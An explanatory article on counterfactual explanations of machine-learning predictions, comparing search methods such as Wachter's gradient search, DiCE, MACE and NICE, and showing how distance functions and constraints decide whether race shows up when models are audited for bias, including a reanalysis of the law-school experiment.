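# Counterfactual explanations of neural network predictions and what they show about dependence on race and other protected attributes

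## What a counterfactual explanation is

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of the smallest change to an input that would have changed a model's output. Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan applicant. The bank could send her the software's formula, a ranking of its inputs, or a single sentence such as "With 5,000 more income you would have been accepted." From that sentence she learns one thing the decision depended on and how far she was from being accepted. She learns almost nothing else about the software, but for many purposes she doesn't need to.

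The smallest change that would produce a different prediction sometimes includes a change to the person's race. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, found such explanations for a small neural network that predicted law students' grades. Researchers have since used the method to look for models that treat people differently by race or sex. How well it detects them depends a good deal on how the size of a change is measured.

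### The basic terms

A model here is a function that a computer has learned from past cases. It takes in facts about a person, called features, such as income, debt and postcode, and returns an output. The output may be a score, such as an estimated probability of default, or the yes or no that a lender gets by comparing the score with a threshold. A neural network is a model that passes the features through layers of simple connected units, with adjustable numbers called weights that set how strongly each unit affects units in the next layer.

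A model is a black box to anyone who can feed it inputs and see its outputs but cannot follow what happens in between. The bank's customers are in that position because the bank keeps its model secret. With a large network, the bank's own staff are partly in that position too. Wachter and colleagues compared networks of more than ten million parameters with the seven or so items that human working memory can hold. A reader can understand a counterfactual explanation without knowing how the model works inside, but computing one may require more than the model's inputs and outputs. The 2017 method uses gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, and *On Explaining Unfairness* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) classes access to gradients separately from black-box access.

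Suppose a bank looks only at income and debt, and approves anyone whose income minus twice their debt is at least 25,000. Our applicant earns 40,000 and owes 10,000, which gives 20,000, so she is 5,000 short. Every possible applicant is a point on a plane, with income along one axis and debt along the other. The decision boundary is the line that separates rejections from approvals. A network with fifty features also has a decision boundary, but it bends and lies in a fifty-dimensional space.

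The counterfactual point is the altered input, here an applicant with an income of 45,000 and a debt of 10,000. It is valid because the model approves it; with the same debt, an income of 43,000 would not be valid. Other valid points exist. The applicant could keep her original income and cut her debt to 7,500, or she could earn 60,000, though that is a larger change than raising her income to 45,000.

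Choosing between more income and less debt requires a distance function, a rule for measuring how far an altered input is from the original. If the bank measures distance in plain money, the debt change is smaller (2,500 against 5,000). If it divides each change by the amount that the feature typically varies among applicants, say 10,000 for income and 2,000 for debt, the income change is smaller (0.5 against 1.25). The same model can therefore give the same applicant different explanations, depending on the distance function. This choice matters for race because someone has to decide how far apart two races are on a scale that also measures money.

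Wachter and colleagues give the general form of a counterfactual explanation: the model returned a certain score because certain variables had certain values, and if those variables had had different values and everything else had stayed the same, it would have returned another score. In life, a pay rise may come with a new job, a new address and a new loan, but the explanation ignores those other changes. It describes the model and makes no claim about the world. Their example is a person who trusts someone for being a Capricorn. The trust would disappear if the other person's birthday fell under a different sign, but that has no bearing on whether Capricorns are trustworthy.

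### The contrast with feature-importance scores

The best-known alternatives give every feature a number that estimates how much it contributed to the score. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) samples inputs near the applicant's and fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs for them. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) switches features one by one from a default value to the applicant's own, in many different orders, and averages the change in the score from switching each feature. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) describe an applicant who learns that income and loan amount were the two most important features in a refusal. She still can't tell whether changing one of them, or even both, would be enough to reverse the decision. A counterfactual explanation identifies changes that would be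 enough, and it reports an output that the model itself gives. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020) object in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* that a method that explains a simpler stand-in isn't guaranteed to be faithful to the original model.

Importance and effect on the decision can come apart completely. Fernández-Loría and colleagues construct a case with three yes-or-no features, all equal to 1, and a system that answers yes when this score reaches 1:

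$$\text{score} = A_1 + A_2 + 10A_1A_3 + 10A_2A_3$$

The score is 22, and SHAP divides it into 6, 6 and 10, so the third feature has the largest weight. Yet that feature never changes a decision, because it adds to the score only when the first or second feature is present, and in those cases the answer is already yes. If the third feature recorded race, a chart of importance scores would rank race first even though changing a person's race would never change their outcome. Running SHAP on the decision instead of the score fixes this, giving weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. But a rule that answers yes only when the first two features are both present gives the same weights. Under that rule, changing either feature reverses the answer, whereas the original rule requires changing both.

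The example favours counterfactuals because the decision is what needs explaining, and Fernández-Loría and colleagues acknowledge that importance scores were designed for a different task. If a lender used the same model score to set an interest rate, the third feature would matter a great deal.

### Origin

The method was developed to explain text classifiers, which have too many features for a score on each one to be useful. Martens and Provost (2011), in *Explaining Documents' Classifications*, worked on classifiers that treat every word in a vocabulary of tens of thousands to millions of words as a feature. Their main case, described at length in the journal article *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, came from online advertising. Firms don't want their advertisements next to pornography or hate speech, so a classifier screens web pages, and somebody then has to tell a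 publisher why the classifier blocked a page.

Martens and Provost instead looked for a set of words whose removal changes the predicted class, where removing only some of them does not. The classifier stopped labelling one web page as adult content when "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult" were all removed. They first thought "welcome" was a mistake, then recalled that adult sites often open with a page that welcomes visitors and has them confirm their age. Explanations typically contained about a dozen words.

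Wachter and colleagues named this as the closest earlier work in machine learning, but thought it too specific to documents because it could only delete words. Their version allows any feature to increase or decrease by any amount, and uses a distance function to determine which change is smallest. They took the underlying idea from philosophy, where David Lewis had analysed "if it had been otherwise" statements in 1973 using the possible worlds closest to our own.

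Sources disagree about who first proposed counterfactual explanations. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, credit the 2017 paper. Fernández-Loría and colleagues, including Provost, trace the idea to the document work and say that others have wrongly thought it limited to text. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes the 2017 method as one of the earliest applications.

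The two lines of work also define an explanation differently, which affects whether race can appear in one. Fernández-Loría and colleagues keep the irreducible set of features and "remove" a feature by setting it to a chosen default, such as the population's average or most common value, so they don't need a distance function. But if the default for race is the most common race, race can never appear in the explanation for an applicant of that race, however much the model relies on it.

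### What people use it for

Wachter and colleagues start from the person affected by a decision, who might want to understand it, contest it, or get a different one next time. An explanation can help with one of these aims but not the others. Fernández-Loría and colleagues imagine a system that warns a man of a high risk of heart attack. The explanation "There would have been no warning if you were not male" helps him understand the warning but doesn't give him anything he can do about it.

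To contest a decision, a person needs a reason that she can check for errors. If our applicant learns that income decided her case, she can check the income that the bank has on file. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets her correct inaccurate data, but as Wachter and colleagues read it, the bank need not say which data mattered, so she might have to look through tens of thousands of items. They also argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, but that companies should provide counterfactuals anyway.

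EU law has since moved towards counterfactual explanations. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. It ruled that people subject to such automated decisions have "a genuine right to an explanation", and that providing a complex formula does not satisfy it. It added that a national court may find it enough to tell the person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is very nearly a counterfactual explanation, though the court did not specify which variations a company has to report.

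Advice on how to get a better decision in future is called recourse. Verma and colleagues illustrate it with Alice, whose bank considers her income, credit score, education and age. Telling her to earn $10,000 more or to take a master's degree is recourse, but telling her to become ten years younger is not, even if the model would approve her at that age. The advice holds only if the bank is still using the same model when she comes back, so Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could bind itself by contract to honour it for a set period.

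There is a fourth use, and it belongs less to the applicant than to a regulator, a journalist or the bank's own staff: auditing a model for dependence on a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law or ethics restricts decisions. Mothilal and colleagues note that some of their generated explanations suggested changes of race or gender, and that people who evaluate a model's fairness could use these to discover bias. Wachter and colleagues mention the possibility too, and propose an interface through which outside auditors could request explanations from a company. They were cautious about it, though, and expected large-scale statistics to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of single decisions could. (Counterfactual fairness, despite its name, is a separate idea: a causal test of whether a prediction would stay the same had the person belonged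 to another group.)

Recourse and auditing have conflicting requirements. Verma and colleagues write that a recommendation should never change a feature such as race, and also that a model is biased if changing a legally sensitive feature changes its prediction. A search designed to give good advice therefore excludes the changes that an auditor is looking for.

### Protected attributes, direct dependence and proxies

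Protected characteristics vary with the law and the setting. Fragkathoulas and colleagues list gender, religion, age, sexual orientation and race among the usual ones. The standard example is race in a lending decision.

A model shows direct dependence when its output differs for two inputs that differ only in the protected attribute. For example, if two applicants have the same income, debts and postcode, but one is recorded as black and the other as white, and the model accepts only the white applicant, its output depends directly on race. A flip test checks for this by changing only the protected attribute and running the model again. Goethals, Martens and Calders (2023), in *PreCoF*, call a model's direct use of such an attribute explicit bias.

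A proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected attribute and can stand in for it in a model. A familiar example is the American zip code. Where people of different races live in different neighbourhoods, a lender who decides by zip code is in effect deciding partly by race, a practice known as redlining. Deleting the race column from the data does not prevent this. *Auditing fairness under unawareness through counterfactual reasoning* addresses the concern that a model can comply with a ban on sensitive features and still discriminate through the remaining ones. A designer also cannot simply delete every proxy. Goethals and colleagues give the example of field of study, which correlates with gender but is hard for an employer to do without in hiring.

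Proxies are a particular problem for counterfactual explanations because an explanation can include only features that the model receives. The word "welcome" was a proxy for an age check, which the document classifier could not represent directly, and someone had to know the web to see the connection. Similarly, a model that receives zip codes but not race may reject an applicant because of where she lives. Her explanation will then include a zip code, and someone who knows the city will have to recognise that it is a proxy for race.

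## How the search finds the smallest change

Finding the nearest valid point is an optimisation problem. A person can solve it by drawing the decision boundary when there are two features, but with fifty the boundary can't be drawn and there are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so a computer has to search. Some search methods can prove that they have found the smallest change, but most can't. If a search misses the smallest change, its result may not show that this change included race.

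### The 2017 objective

Wachter and colleagues reused the machinery that trains neural networks. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the known answers for past cases. Their search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input instead, looking for an altered input $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2+d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $f(x')$ is the model's output for the altered input $x'$, $y'$ is the desired output and $d$ is the distance function. The squared term measures how far the model's output is from the desired output, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term relative to the distance term.

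If a candidate $x'$ misses the target, even slightly, a large enough $\lambda$ makes its total too large to be the minimum. For a candidate that hits the target, the squared term is zero for any $\lambda$, so only the distance is left to minimise. The formula therefore expresses "the nearest input with output $y'$" in a form that suits a gradient method. A computer can't raise $\lambda$ to infinity, so it solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the output is close enough to the target.

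Take the earlier applicant, who earns 40,000 and whose income minus twice her debt falls 5,000 short of the bank's threshold. Count money in thousands and scale the changes as before, dividing income by 10 and debt by 2, which makes income the cheaper route. If $a$ is her raise, the total to minimise is $\lambda(5-a)^2+a/10$, and the minimum lies at

$$a=5-\frac{1}{20\lambda}$$

At $\lambda=0.01$ the best raise is zero, because the penalty for missing the target is smaller than the penalty for moving. The best raise is 4,500 at $\lambda=0.1$, 4,950 at $\lambda=1$, and 4,995 at $\lambda=10$. As $\lambda$ grows, the raise approaches 5,000 but never reaches it.

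The bank still rejects an applicant with an income of 44,995, so whoever runs the search has to aim slightly past the threshold, or at least check the result with the model. Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2025), in *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, ran the 2017 method on four datasets about credit, income and law-school tests, and only 57 to 73 percent of the points it returned were valid. A search can return an invalid point by stopping just short of the boundary.

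A run on a real network starts with random values for every feature of $x'$. The computer then works out the gradient of the total:

$$2\lambda\,(f(x')-y')\,\nabla f(x')+\nabla d(x,x')$$

The term $\nabla f(x')$ is the model's gradient, so the search needs more than black-box access. The computer repeatedly moves each feature a small step in the direction that lowers the total. Wachter and colleagues used Adam, a standard training algorithm that sets the step size for each feature from that feature's recent gradients, but found that any algorithm that can train the network works about equally well. When the total stops falling, the computer compares the output with the target. If the gap is too wide, it raises $\lambda$ and descends again. It then repeats the whole run several times from new random values and keeps the best result.

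Restarting the search from different points reduces the risk of ending at a local minimum, a point from which every small step makes the total worse even though a lower total exists elsewhere. The bank's rule is linear, so the total has only one minimum and every start leads to the same raise. A neural network's boundary bends, so the network might approve people with slightly lower debts and people with slightly higher incomes but reject those in between. A run that starts at a low debt can then settle on the debt change, because it would have to pass through points with a higher total to reach the smaller income change.

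The applicant may not mind if the search misses the smallest change, since the advice would still work. The miss matters more to an auditor, because if the smallest change included race and the search returned a change in debt instead, the explanation would leave race out. Restarting the search more times makes this less likely but cannot prove that no smaller change exists.

For $d$, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute changes after dividing each by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of its values from their own median:

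$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

A distance function that adds absolute changes tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short. In the bank example, only income changed. If the function had added squared changes instead, the smallest change would have been to raise income by about 4,310 and cut debt by about 345.

### Several explanations at once

The smallest change may be one that the applicant can't make. Mothilal and colleagues therefore built DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which searches for $k$ counterfactual points $c_1,\dots,c_k$ together by minimising

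$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\text{yloss}(f(c_i),y)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i}d(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\det(K)$$

In this formula, $\lambda_1$ weights the distance, not the prediction error. DiCE also doesn't raise its weights during a run. Mothilal and colleagues fixed them at 0.5 and 1 for everyone because they thought it problematic to give different people explanations made with different settings.

The term yloss replaces the squared error. Suppose a model outputs a probability of repayment and the lender approves anyone above 0.5. A squared error with a target of 1 keeps pushing the applicant towards certainty long after the lender would have said yes. DiCE uses a hinge loss, which stops pushing:

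$$\max\big(0,\;1-z\cdot\text{logit}(f(c))\big)$$

The logit is the network's raw score before it becomes a probability, and it is 0 at a probability of 0.5. The value of $z$ is 1 if the desired output is a yes and −1 if a no. For a desired yes, the penalty reaches zero at a logit of 1, or a probability of about 0.73, so the points end up a little past the boundary. When Mothilal and colleagues used the absolute error instead, they had trouble with numerical features such as income running to their extreme values.

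The determinant is larger when the points are more varied. Each entry of the table $K$ is $1/(1+\text{distance})$ for a pair of points. For two points at distance $D$, the determinant is $1-1/(1+D)^2$, which is 0 if they are identical and 0.75 if they are one unit apart. The formula subtracts the determinant, so the search favors points that are spread out.

Wachter and colleagues had suggested a simpler way to get varied explanations by restarting the search from random points and collecting the different local minima it reached. Mothilal and colleagues tested this on 500 people from each of four datasets. One was COMPAS, which holds records of American defendants and has a single numerical feature, the number of prior offences. When they sought ten explanations on COMPAS, random restarts produced mostly duplicates and failures, while DiCE's points were nearly all distinct and valid. DiCE's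 points also lay farther from the original, as expected, because DiCE pushes them apart.

DiCE represents a category by one-hot encoding, a row of zeros with a single 1 in that category's position. During the search, these entries can take any value between 0 and 1, with a penalty if they don't add up to 1. At the end, DiCE picks the category with the largest entry.

After the search, DiCE goes back over the small changes and restores features to their original values, one at a time, as long as the output stays the same. This removes unnecessary changes, but only to continuous features such as income or age. If the search changed a person's race unnecessarily, that change stays in the explanation. Readers who find race in a DiCE explanation can check whether the change was needed by restoring the original value by hand and running the model again.

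### Exact solvers

*Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2020) presents a method, MACE, that can prove no nearer counterfactual exists, which restarts can't do. MACE translates the whole model into a logical formula. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If $z$ is the unit's input and $\hat z$ its output, the translation is "either $z\ge 0$ and $\hat z=z$, or $z<0$ and $\hat z=0$". MACE joins these statements for all units and adds the conditions that the model's output must differ from the original one and that the distance from the original input must be at most $\delta$.

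The search passes a formula to a satisfiability solver, a program that either finds values that make the formula true or proves that there are none. With distances scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the first query checks whether a valid point exists within 0.5 of the original input. If one does, the next query uses 0.25, and otherwise 0.75. Ten queries determine the smallest distance to within 0.001. The last query that finds no valid point proves that none exists within the distance it tested, so if race appears in the explanation, that isn't because of where the search began.

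"Model-agnostic" in the title means that the method works for decision trees, random forests, logistic regression and neural networks. The solver still needs the full model, so an outside auditor who can only submit inputs and see the outputs can't use it.

Karimi and colleagues ran MACE on 500 rejected people from each of three datasets, and it found a point for every one. On average, its points were 70 percent closer than those of competing methods on the Adult dataset of American incomes, 75 percent closer on credit data and 21 percent closer on COMPAS. The competitors didn't include the 2017 gradient search, so we can't use these figures to estimate how much local minima worsen that method's results.

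The proof takes a great deal of computing. Every ReLU unit is either on or off, and twenty units already have more than a million on–off patterns. Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, report that MACE may never finish on a network of that size. They use mixed-integer programming, which minimises a quantity under linear constraints while requiring some of the variables to be whole numbers. Each unit gets a switch $s$ that is 0 or 1, and if the unit's input must lie between $l$ and $u$, four constraints describe it exactly:

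$$\hat z\ge 0,\qquad \hat z\ge z,\qquad \hat z\le u\,s,\qquad \hat z\le z-l(1-s)$$

Setting $s=1$ forces $\hat z=z$, and setting $s=0$ forces $\hat z=0$. The bounds save time because a unit whose input can't be negative within the region under search needs no switch. One version of the method therefore starts with a tiny region around the applicant, where the bounds settle most switches, and doubles its radius until it finds a valid point. Categories also get 0-or-1 variables, which must add up to one so that the altered person always belongs to a single category.

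On a network with two layers of ten units, this method found nearer points than DiCE and took less time. DiCE also failed to find any explanation for two of 500 people in the Adult data. DiCE's running time scaled better to larger networks, but its points were much farther away. As the networks grew, numerical errors in the solver sometimes caused the first method to miss explanations or return larger distances, so its guarantee is less reliable in practice for large networks.

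### Starting from a real case

Many of the best models for tabular data are ensembles of decision trees. Their output changes in steps, so gradients can't guide the search. Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022) designed *NICE* to work with any model, always produce an explanation and do so quickly. They had in mind uses such as Belgian customs, which processes about 9.5 declarations a second.

NICE (Nearest Instance Counterfactual Explanations) searches the training data for the nearest case that the model correctly puts in the other class. For our applicant, this is someone the bank's model approves and who did repay. Suppose that person earns 52,000 and owes 8,000. NICE copies this neighbour's values into the applicant's record one at a time, each time choosing the value that moves the score most towards approval, and stops when the output changes. Copying the debt gives a score of 24,000,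 which isn't enough. Copying the income gives 32,000, so NICE recommends an income of 52,000. This change is valid, but it requires a raise of 12,000 when 5,000 would be enough.

NICE always finds a counterfactual, because if it copies all the neighbour's features it arrives at the neighbour, whom the model approves. If twenty features differ, it needs at most 210 queries to the model. But it considers only mixtures of the applicant and this neighbour. If they have the same race, race can't appear in the explanation, even if changing the applicant's recorded race alone would get her approved. The neighbour will often share her race, since a difference in race adds to the distance NICE uses to choose the neighbour.

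| Method | Access needed | Feature types | Smallest change guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 gradient search | Gradients | Numerical; categories need separate runs with the value held fixed | No |
| DiCE | Gradients | Numerical and categorical | No |
| MACE | The full model | Numerical and categorical | Yes, to within a chosen tolerance |
| Mixed-integer programming | All weights of a ReLU network | Numerical and categorical | Yes, apart from numerical errors |
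| NICE | Outputs and the training data | Numerical and categorical | No |

The last row usually describes an outside auditor's situation, if the company shares any training data at all. The guarantees are available mainly to the company or to a regulator that can demand the model.

### Adversarial examples

The same optimisation produces adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. DeepFool, a well-known attack on image classifiers, finds the smallest change to an image that changes its label. Wachter and colleagues call the result "a counterfactual by a different name" and note that many of the attackers' optimisation techniques apply directly to explanations. Researchers developed the exact solvers to prove that a network has no adversarial example within a given distance of an input, which is the same as proving that no valid counterfactual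 point lies there.

Adversarial examples still make poor explanations. The usual attacks change very many pixels by amounts too small to see, and no one could usefully describe such a change in a sentence. A distance function that favours few changes deals with this problem, but the altered images also seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, where the training data did little to shape the network's behaviour.

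Tabular data has such regions too. A lender's network might approve a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment because the data contained nobody like that. This point is a valid counterfactual and may be the nearest one, but no applicant could match it. Wachter and colleagues conclude that coming from a possible world is at least as important for a counterfactual as being close to the original input.

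None of this is a drawback for an attacker. Karimi and colleagues point out that an adversarial change has to escape human notice, whereas a counterfactual explanation has to be plausible data about a person.

### Plausibility constraints

A plausibility constraint rules out counterfactual points that couldn't describe a real person, or changes that a person couldn't make. The simplest constraints deal with one feature at a time. Karimi and colleagues require each value to be of the right type and within the range seen in the training data. They can also let a feature such as age only increase, or freeze it so that it can't change at all. In an exact solver, each constraint is another clause in the formula. A gradient search can freeze a feature by setting its gradient to zero.

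Karimi and colleagues measured how freezing a feature affects the distance to the nearest counterfactual. They explained a random forest trained on the Adult data and found that many of the smallest changes altered age, often making the person younger. Age changed in 13 percent of cases when distance was the number of altered features, in 20 percent when it was the sum of the sizes of the changes, and in 84 percent when it was the largest single change. When they froze age and searched again for the people affected, the distance to the nearest valid point doubled on average with summed changes. The unconstrained search had shown how heavily the forest relied on age. Freezing race would likewise hide a reliance on race.

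Single-feature constraints wouldn't catch the 19-year-old with thirty years of employment, since both numbers are ordinary on their own. Mothilal and colleagues filter out some impossible combinations after the explanations are generated, such as one in which a person gains a degree while growing younger. A more general approach is to learn from the training data which combinations are normal. One version of NICE uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a record and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction is poor for records unlike those in the training data, so NICE favours copies with low reconstruction error. Brughmans and colleagues found that more plausible explanations tended to need more or larger changes.

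Zhang and colleagues generate the counterfactual point with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic records by removing a little noise at a time. Their method adds noise to the applicant's record and then removes it step by step. At each step, one gradient moves the numerical features towards the desired output and another moves them back towards their original values. Gradients can't act on a choice between separate categories, so the method uses the Gumbel-softmax formula to replace each one-hot row with a soft mixture of categories, then gradually sharpens the mixture until one category is left.

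Between 94 and 99 percent of the resulting points were valid, and they resembled real members of the desired class more closely than the 2017 method's points did. They were also much farther from the original inputs. On the Adult data, the average squared distance over the numerical features was 0.85, compared with 0.27 for the 2017 method. The 0.27 figure makes the 2017 method look somewhat better than it is, because the average as Zhang and colleagues define it includes points that failed to change the output.

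The diffusion method's results on data from the lender LendingClub are more troubling for an audit. The classifier's decisions depended mainly on credit score and little on the length of the loan. The other methods mostly left the loan length alone, but the diffusion method also changed it to match the approved loans. In the same way, if most approved applicants in the data are white, a method that imitates them may change a person's race even though the model doesn't use it.

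### Explanations that hold across equally good models

Every method so far explains one fixed model. But a bank that retrains its model on the same data may get a different one that is just as accurate, and a point on the old boundary can easily fall on the wrong side of the new one. *ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2026) searches for the nearest point that would be valid under all the nearly equally good models, called the Rashomon set. If one such model required an income of 45,000 from our applicant and another required 47,000, the search would return 47,000.

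There are infinitely many such models, so ElliCE approximates their weights by an ellipsoid around those of the best-fitting model, $\hat\theta$. For a linear model, the lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives to $x'$ then has an exact formula, and the search requires this score to reach the threshold $t$:

$$\hat\theta^{\top}x'-\sqrt{2\epsilon\,x'^{\top}H^{-1}x'}\;\ge\;t$$

The tolerance $\epsilon$ is how much worse a model may fit the data and still count as equally good. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from $\hat\theta$. Where the data constrain the weights only weakly, the predictions of equally good models differ more, and the formula subtracts a larger safety margin. Turbal and colleagues prove that a larger tolerance always gives a larger distance. For neural networks, they let only the last layer's weights vary, so the guarantee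 doesn't cover a retrained network whose earlier layers have changed.

ElliCE was tested on credit data from the company FICO by perturbing a network's weights at random. A point counted as robust only if every perturbed network accepted it. All of ElliCE's points passed, compared with only 1 percent of those from T:Rex, an earlier method with the same aim. But ElliCE's points were about 60 percent farther from the original than T:Rex's.

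The extra distance is worthwhile for recourse, because it protects an applicant who follows the advice and reapplies a year later. It makes less sense in an audit, where the aim is to learn how the model in use treats people. A point chosen to satisfy other models as well may include changes that the audited model doesn't require.

### The kind of reason a search returns

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, ask what an explanation would mean if the search were perfect. They list nine properties one might want from a method, such as always returning an explanation, and prove which combinations are possible. These combinations lead to five families of explanation. Every method that looks for the nearest input with a different output belongs to the same family, whatever its distance function. Amgoud and Cooper call this family's explanations credulous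 sufficient reasons.

They illustrate this with a classifier that decides where to take a friend. If it is freezing and she likes reading, the classifier chooses the cinema. If she liked skiing instead, it would choose the mountains, so "skiing" is a correct counterfactual explanation. But on a mild day, it chooses the cinema even for a friend who likes skiing. The new value changes the decision only in combination with the rest of the input. Similarly, if a search finds that our applicant would have been approved if she were white, this holds for someone with her income, debts and address. It doesn't follow that the model approves white applicants in general, or that it would have rejected her if she were of any other race.

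A claim about every other race would need a different kind of explanation, which Amgoud and Cooper call a necessary reason. This is a part of the input that can't be replaced without changing the output. On a mild day with a friend who likes climbing, the classifier outputs the mountains, and "mild" is a necessary reason because both hot and freezing weather would change the output. On a freezing day with the friend who likes reading, there are no necessary reasons, and Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can guarantee one for every input.

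## The law-school experiment in which race changed

Wachter and colleagues tried their counterfactual search on records of American law students, and some of the explanations changed a student's race. The experiment was small, with five students, three inputs and three distance functions. Whether race appeared in an explanation depended on how they measured distance and how they treated a feature that can only be 0 or 1.

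### The data and the network

The records come from a Law School Admission Council survey of students who entered law school in fall 1991. The council wanted to check rumours that very few examinees of colour passed the bar exam (Wightman, 1998, *LSAC National Longitudinal Bar Passage Study*). It invited 172 schools, and 163 took part.

Fairness researchers later cut the survey down to a few columns. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) used a version with 21,790 students. Wachter and colleagues chose the data because models trained on it are known to be biased against black students. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) still uses it, predicting the same grade from the same three inputs as the 2017 experiment.

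The network receives a student's race, Law School Admission Test (LSAT) score, and grade average from before law school. It predicts the student's first-year grade on a scale where 0 is average. According to *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021), LSAT scores in this data range from 11 to 48 and grade averages from 1.5 to 4.0.

Wachter and colleagues describe the race codes as 0 for white and 1 for black. Russell, one of the three who ran the experiment, says in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) that 0 covered everyone who did not identify as black, so "white" in the experiment's results may mean "not black".

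Wachter and colleagues describe the network as having two hidden layers of 20 units and 941 weights, but three inputs and two such layers give only 521. A third hidden layer of 20 units would bring the total to 941, so either the count or the description is wrong, though the error doesn't affect anything below.

For each of five students, the researchers asked what would have to change for the network to predict a score of 0, the average. Persons 1 and 2 are above average, so the change would have to lower their predicted scores. Persons 3 and 4 are black, and the other three are white.

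### Plain squared distance

The first distance function squares the change in each feature and adds up the squares, with no scaling. Each cell below gives the grade average, LSAT score and race, in that order.

| Person | Original | Predicted score | Race free to vary | Race held at 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1, 39.0, 0 | 0.17 | 3.0, 39.0, 0.3 | 1.5, 38.4, 0 |
| 2 | 3.7, 48.0, 0 | 0.54 | 3.5, 47.9, 0.9 | −1.6, 45.9, 0 |
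| 3 | 3.3, 28.0, 1 | −0.77 | 3.5, 28.1, −0.3 | 5.3, 28.9, 0 |
| 4 | 2.4, 28.5, 1 | −0.83 | 2.6, 28.6, −0.4 | 4.8, 29.4, 0 |
| 5 | 2.7, 18.3, 0 | −0.57 | 2.9, 18.4, −1.0 | 8.4, 20.6, 0 |

When race could vary, the search treated it as an ordinary number. It gave Person 3, who is black, a race of −0.3 and Person 2, who is white, a race of 0.9, though neither value corresponds to any person's race.

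The published results are regular enough to work out roughly how the network responds to each input. An extra LSAT point adds about 0.035 to the predicted score and an extra grade point about 0.09, while changing race from white to black subtracts about 0.58. When distance is a sum of squares and the model is close to linear, the smallest change moves each feature in proportion to its effect. To close a gap of $g$ in the score, race therefore moves by

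$$\frac{0.58}{0.58^2+0.09^2+0.035^2}\,g\approx 1.7\,g$$

Person 2's score has to fall by 0.54, which moves race up by about 0.9, and Person 5's has to rise by 0.57, which moves race down by about 1.0. The other three race values in the table also fit the formula. Almost all of the change in score comes from race because one unit of race covers the whole step from white to black, whereas one unit of LSAT is a single point on a test.

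Researchers who study adversarial examples usually cap impossible values, which here would mean limiting race to the range from 0 to 1. Capping would have changed the three negative values to 0 but left 0.3 and 0.9 unchanged. Wachter and colleagues instead ran the search twice for each student, with race fixed first at 0 and then at 1, and kept the answer closer to the original.

That gave every student a possible race, but some grade averages were now impossible. Person 2 now needs a grade average of −1.6 and Person 5 needs 8.4, on a scale that ends at 4.0. The distance function treats a change of one grade point as equal to a change of one LSAT point, although a grade point is a far bigger step and has more effect on the prediction. *Fair Generalized Linear Models with a Convex Penalty* (2022) reports that the middle half of students had LSAT scores between 33 and 41 and grade averages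 between 3.0 and 3.5.

Person 2's result also doesn't fit the procedure. Moving from a grade average of 3.7 to −1.6 and from an LSAT of 48.0 to 45.9 gives a squared distance of about 32. Switching this student's race to black adds only 1 to the distance and, by the estimates above, takes the prediction from 0.54 to about −0.04. A small rise in grades would then bring it to the target, for a total distance of about 1.2. If the search kept the closer of two answers, Person 2's explanation should have changed race. The run with race fixed at 1 may have failed for this student, or the comparison may have gone wrong. In all three versions of the experiment, every published answer in which race was held fixed has it at 0.

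### Scaling the features

The second distance function divides each change by the feature's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread, and then squares the result. The third is the MAD-weighted sum of absolute changes that Wachter and colleagues recommend.

| Person | Scaled squares, race free | Scaled squares, race held | MAD, race free | MAD, race held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
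| 1 | 3.0, 37.0, 0.2 | 3.0, 34.0, 0 | 3.1, 35.0, 0.1 | 3.1, 34.0, 0 |
| 2 | 3.5, 39.5, 0.4 | 3.5, 33.1, 0 | 3.7, 33.5, 0.0 | 3.7, 32.4, 0 |
| 3 | 3.5, 39.8, 0.4 | 3.4, 33.4, 0 | 3.3, 34.4, 0.1 | 3.3, 33.5, 0 |
| 4 | 2.7, 37.4, 0.2 | 2.6, 35.7, 0 | 2.4, 39.3, 0.2 | 2.4, 35.8, 0 |
| 5 | 2.8, 28.1, −0.4 | 2.9, 34.1, 0 | 2.7, 35.8, 0.1 | 2.7, 34.9, 0 |

Scaling fixed the problem with the grade averages. When race was held fixed and the search used squared distances, no grade average changed by more than 0.2, and all stayed within the range of real students. Scaling did not fix the problem with race, which still took values such as 0.4 and −0.4 whenever the search could change it. A feature with only two possible values needs separate treatment, however well the other features are scaled.

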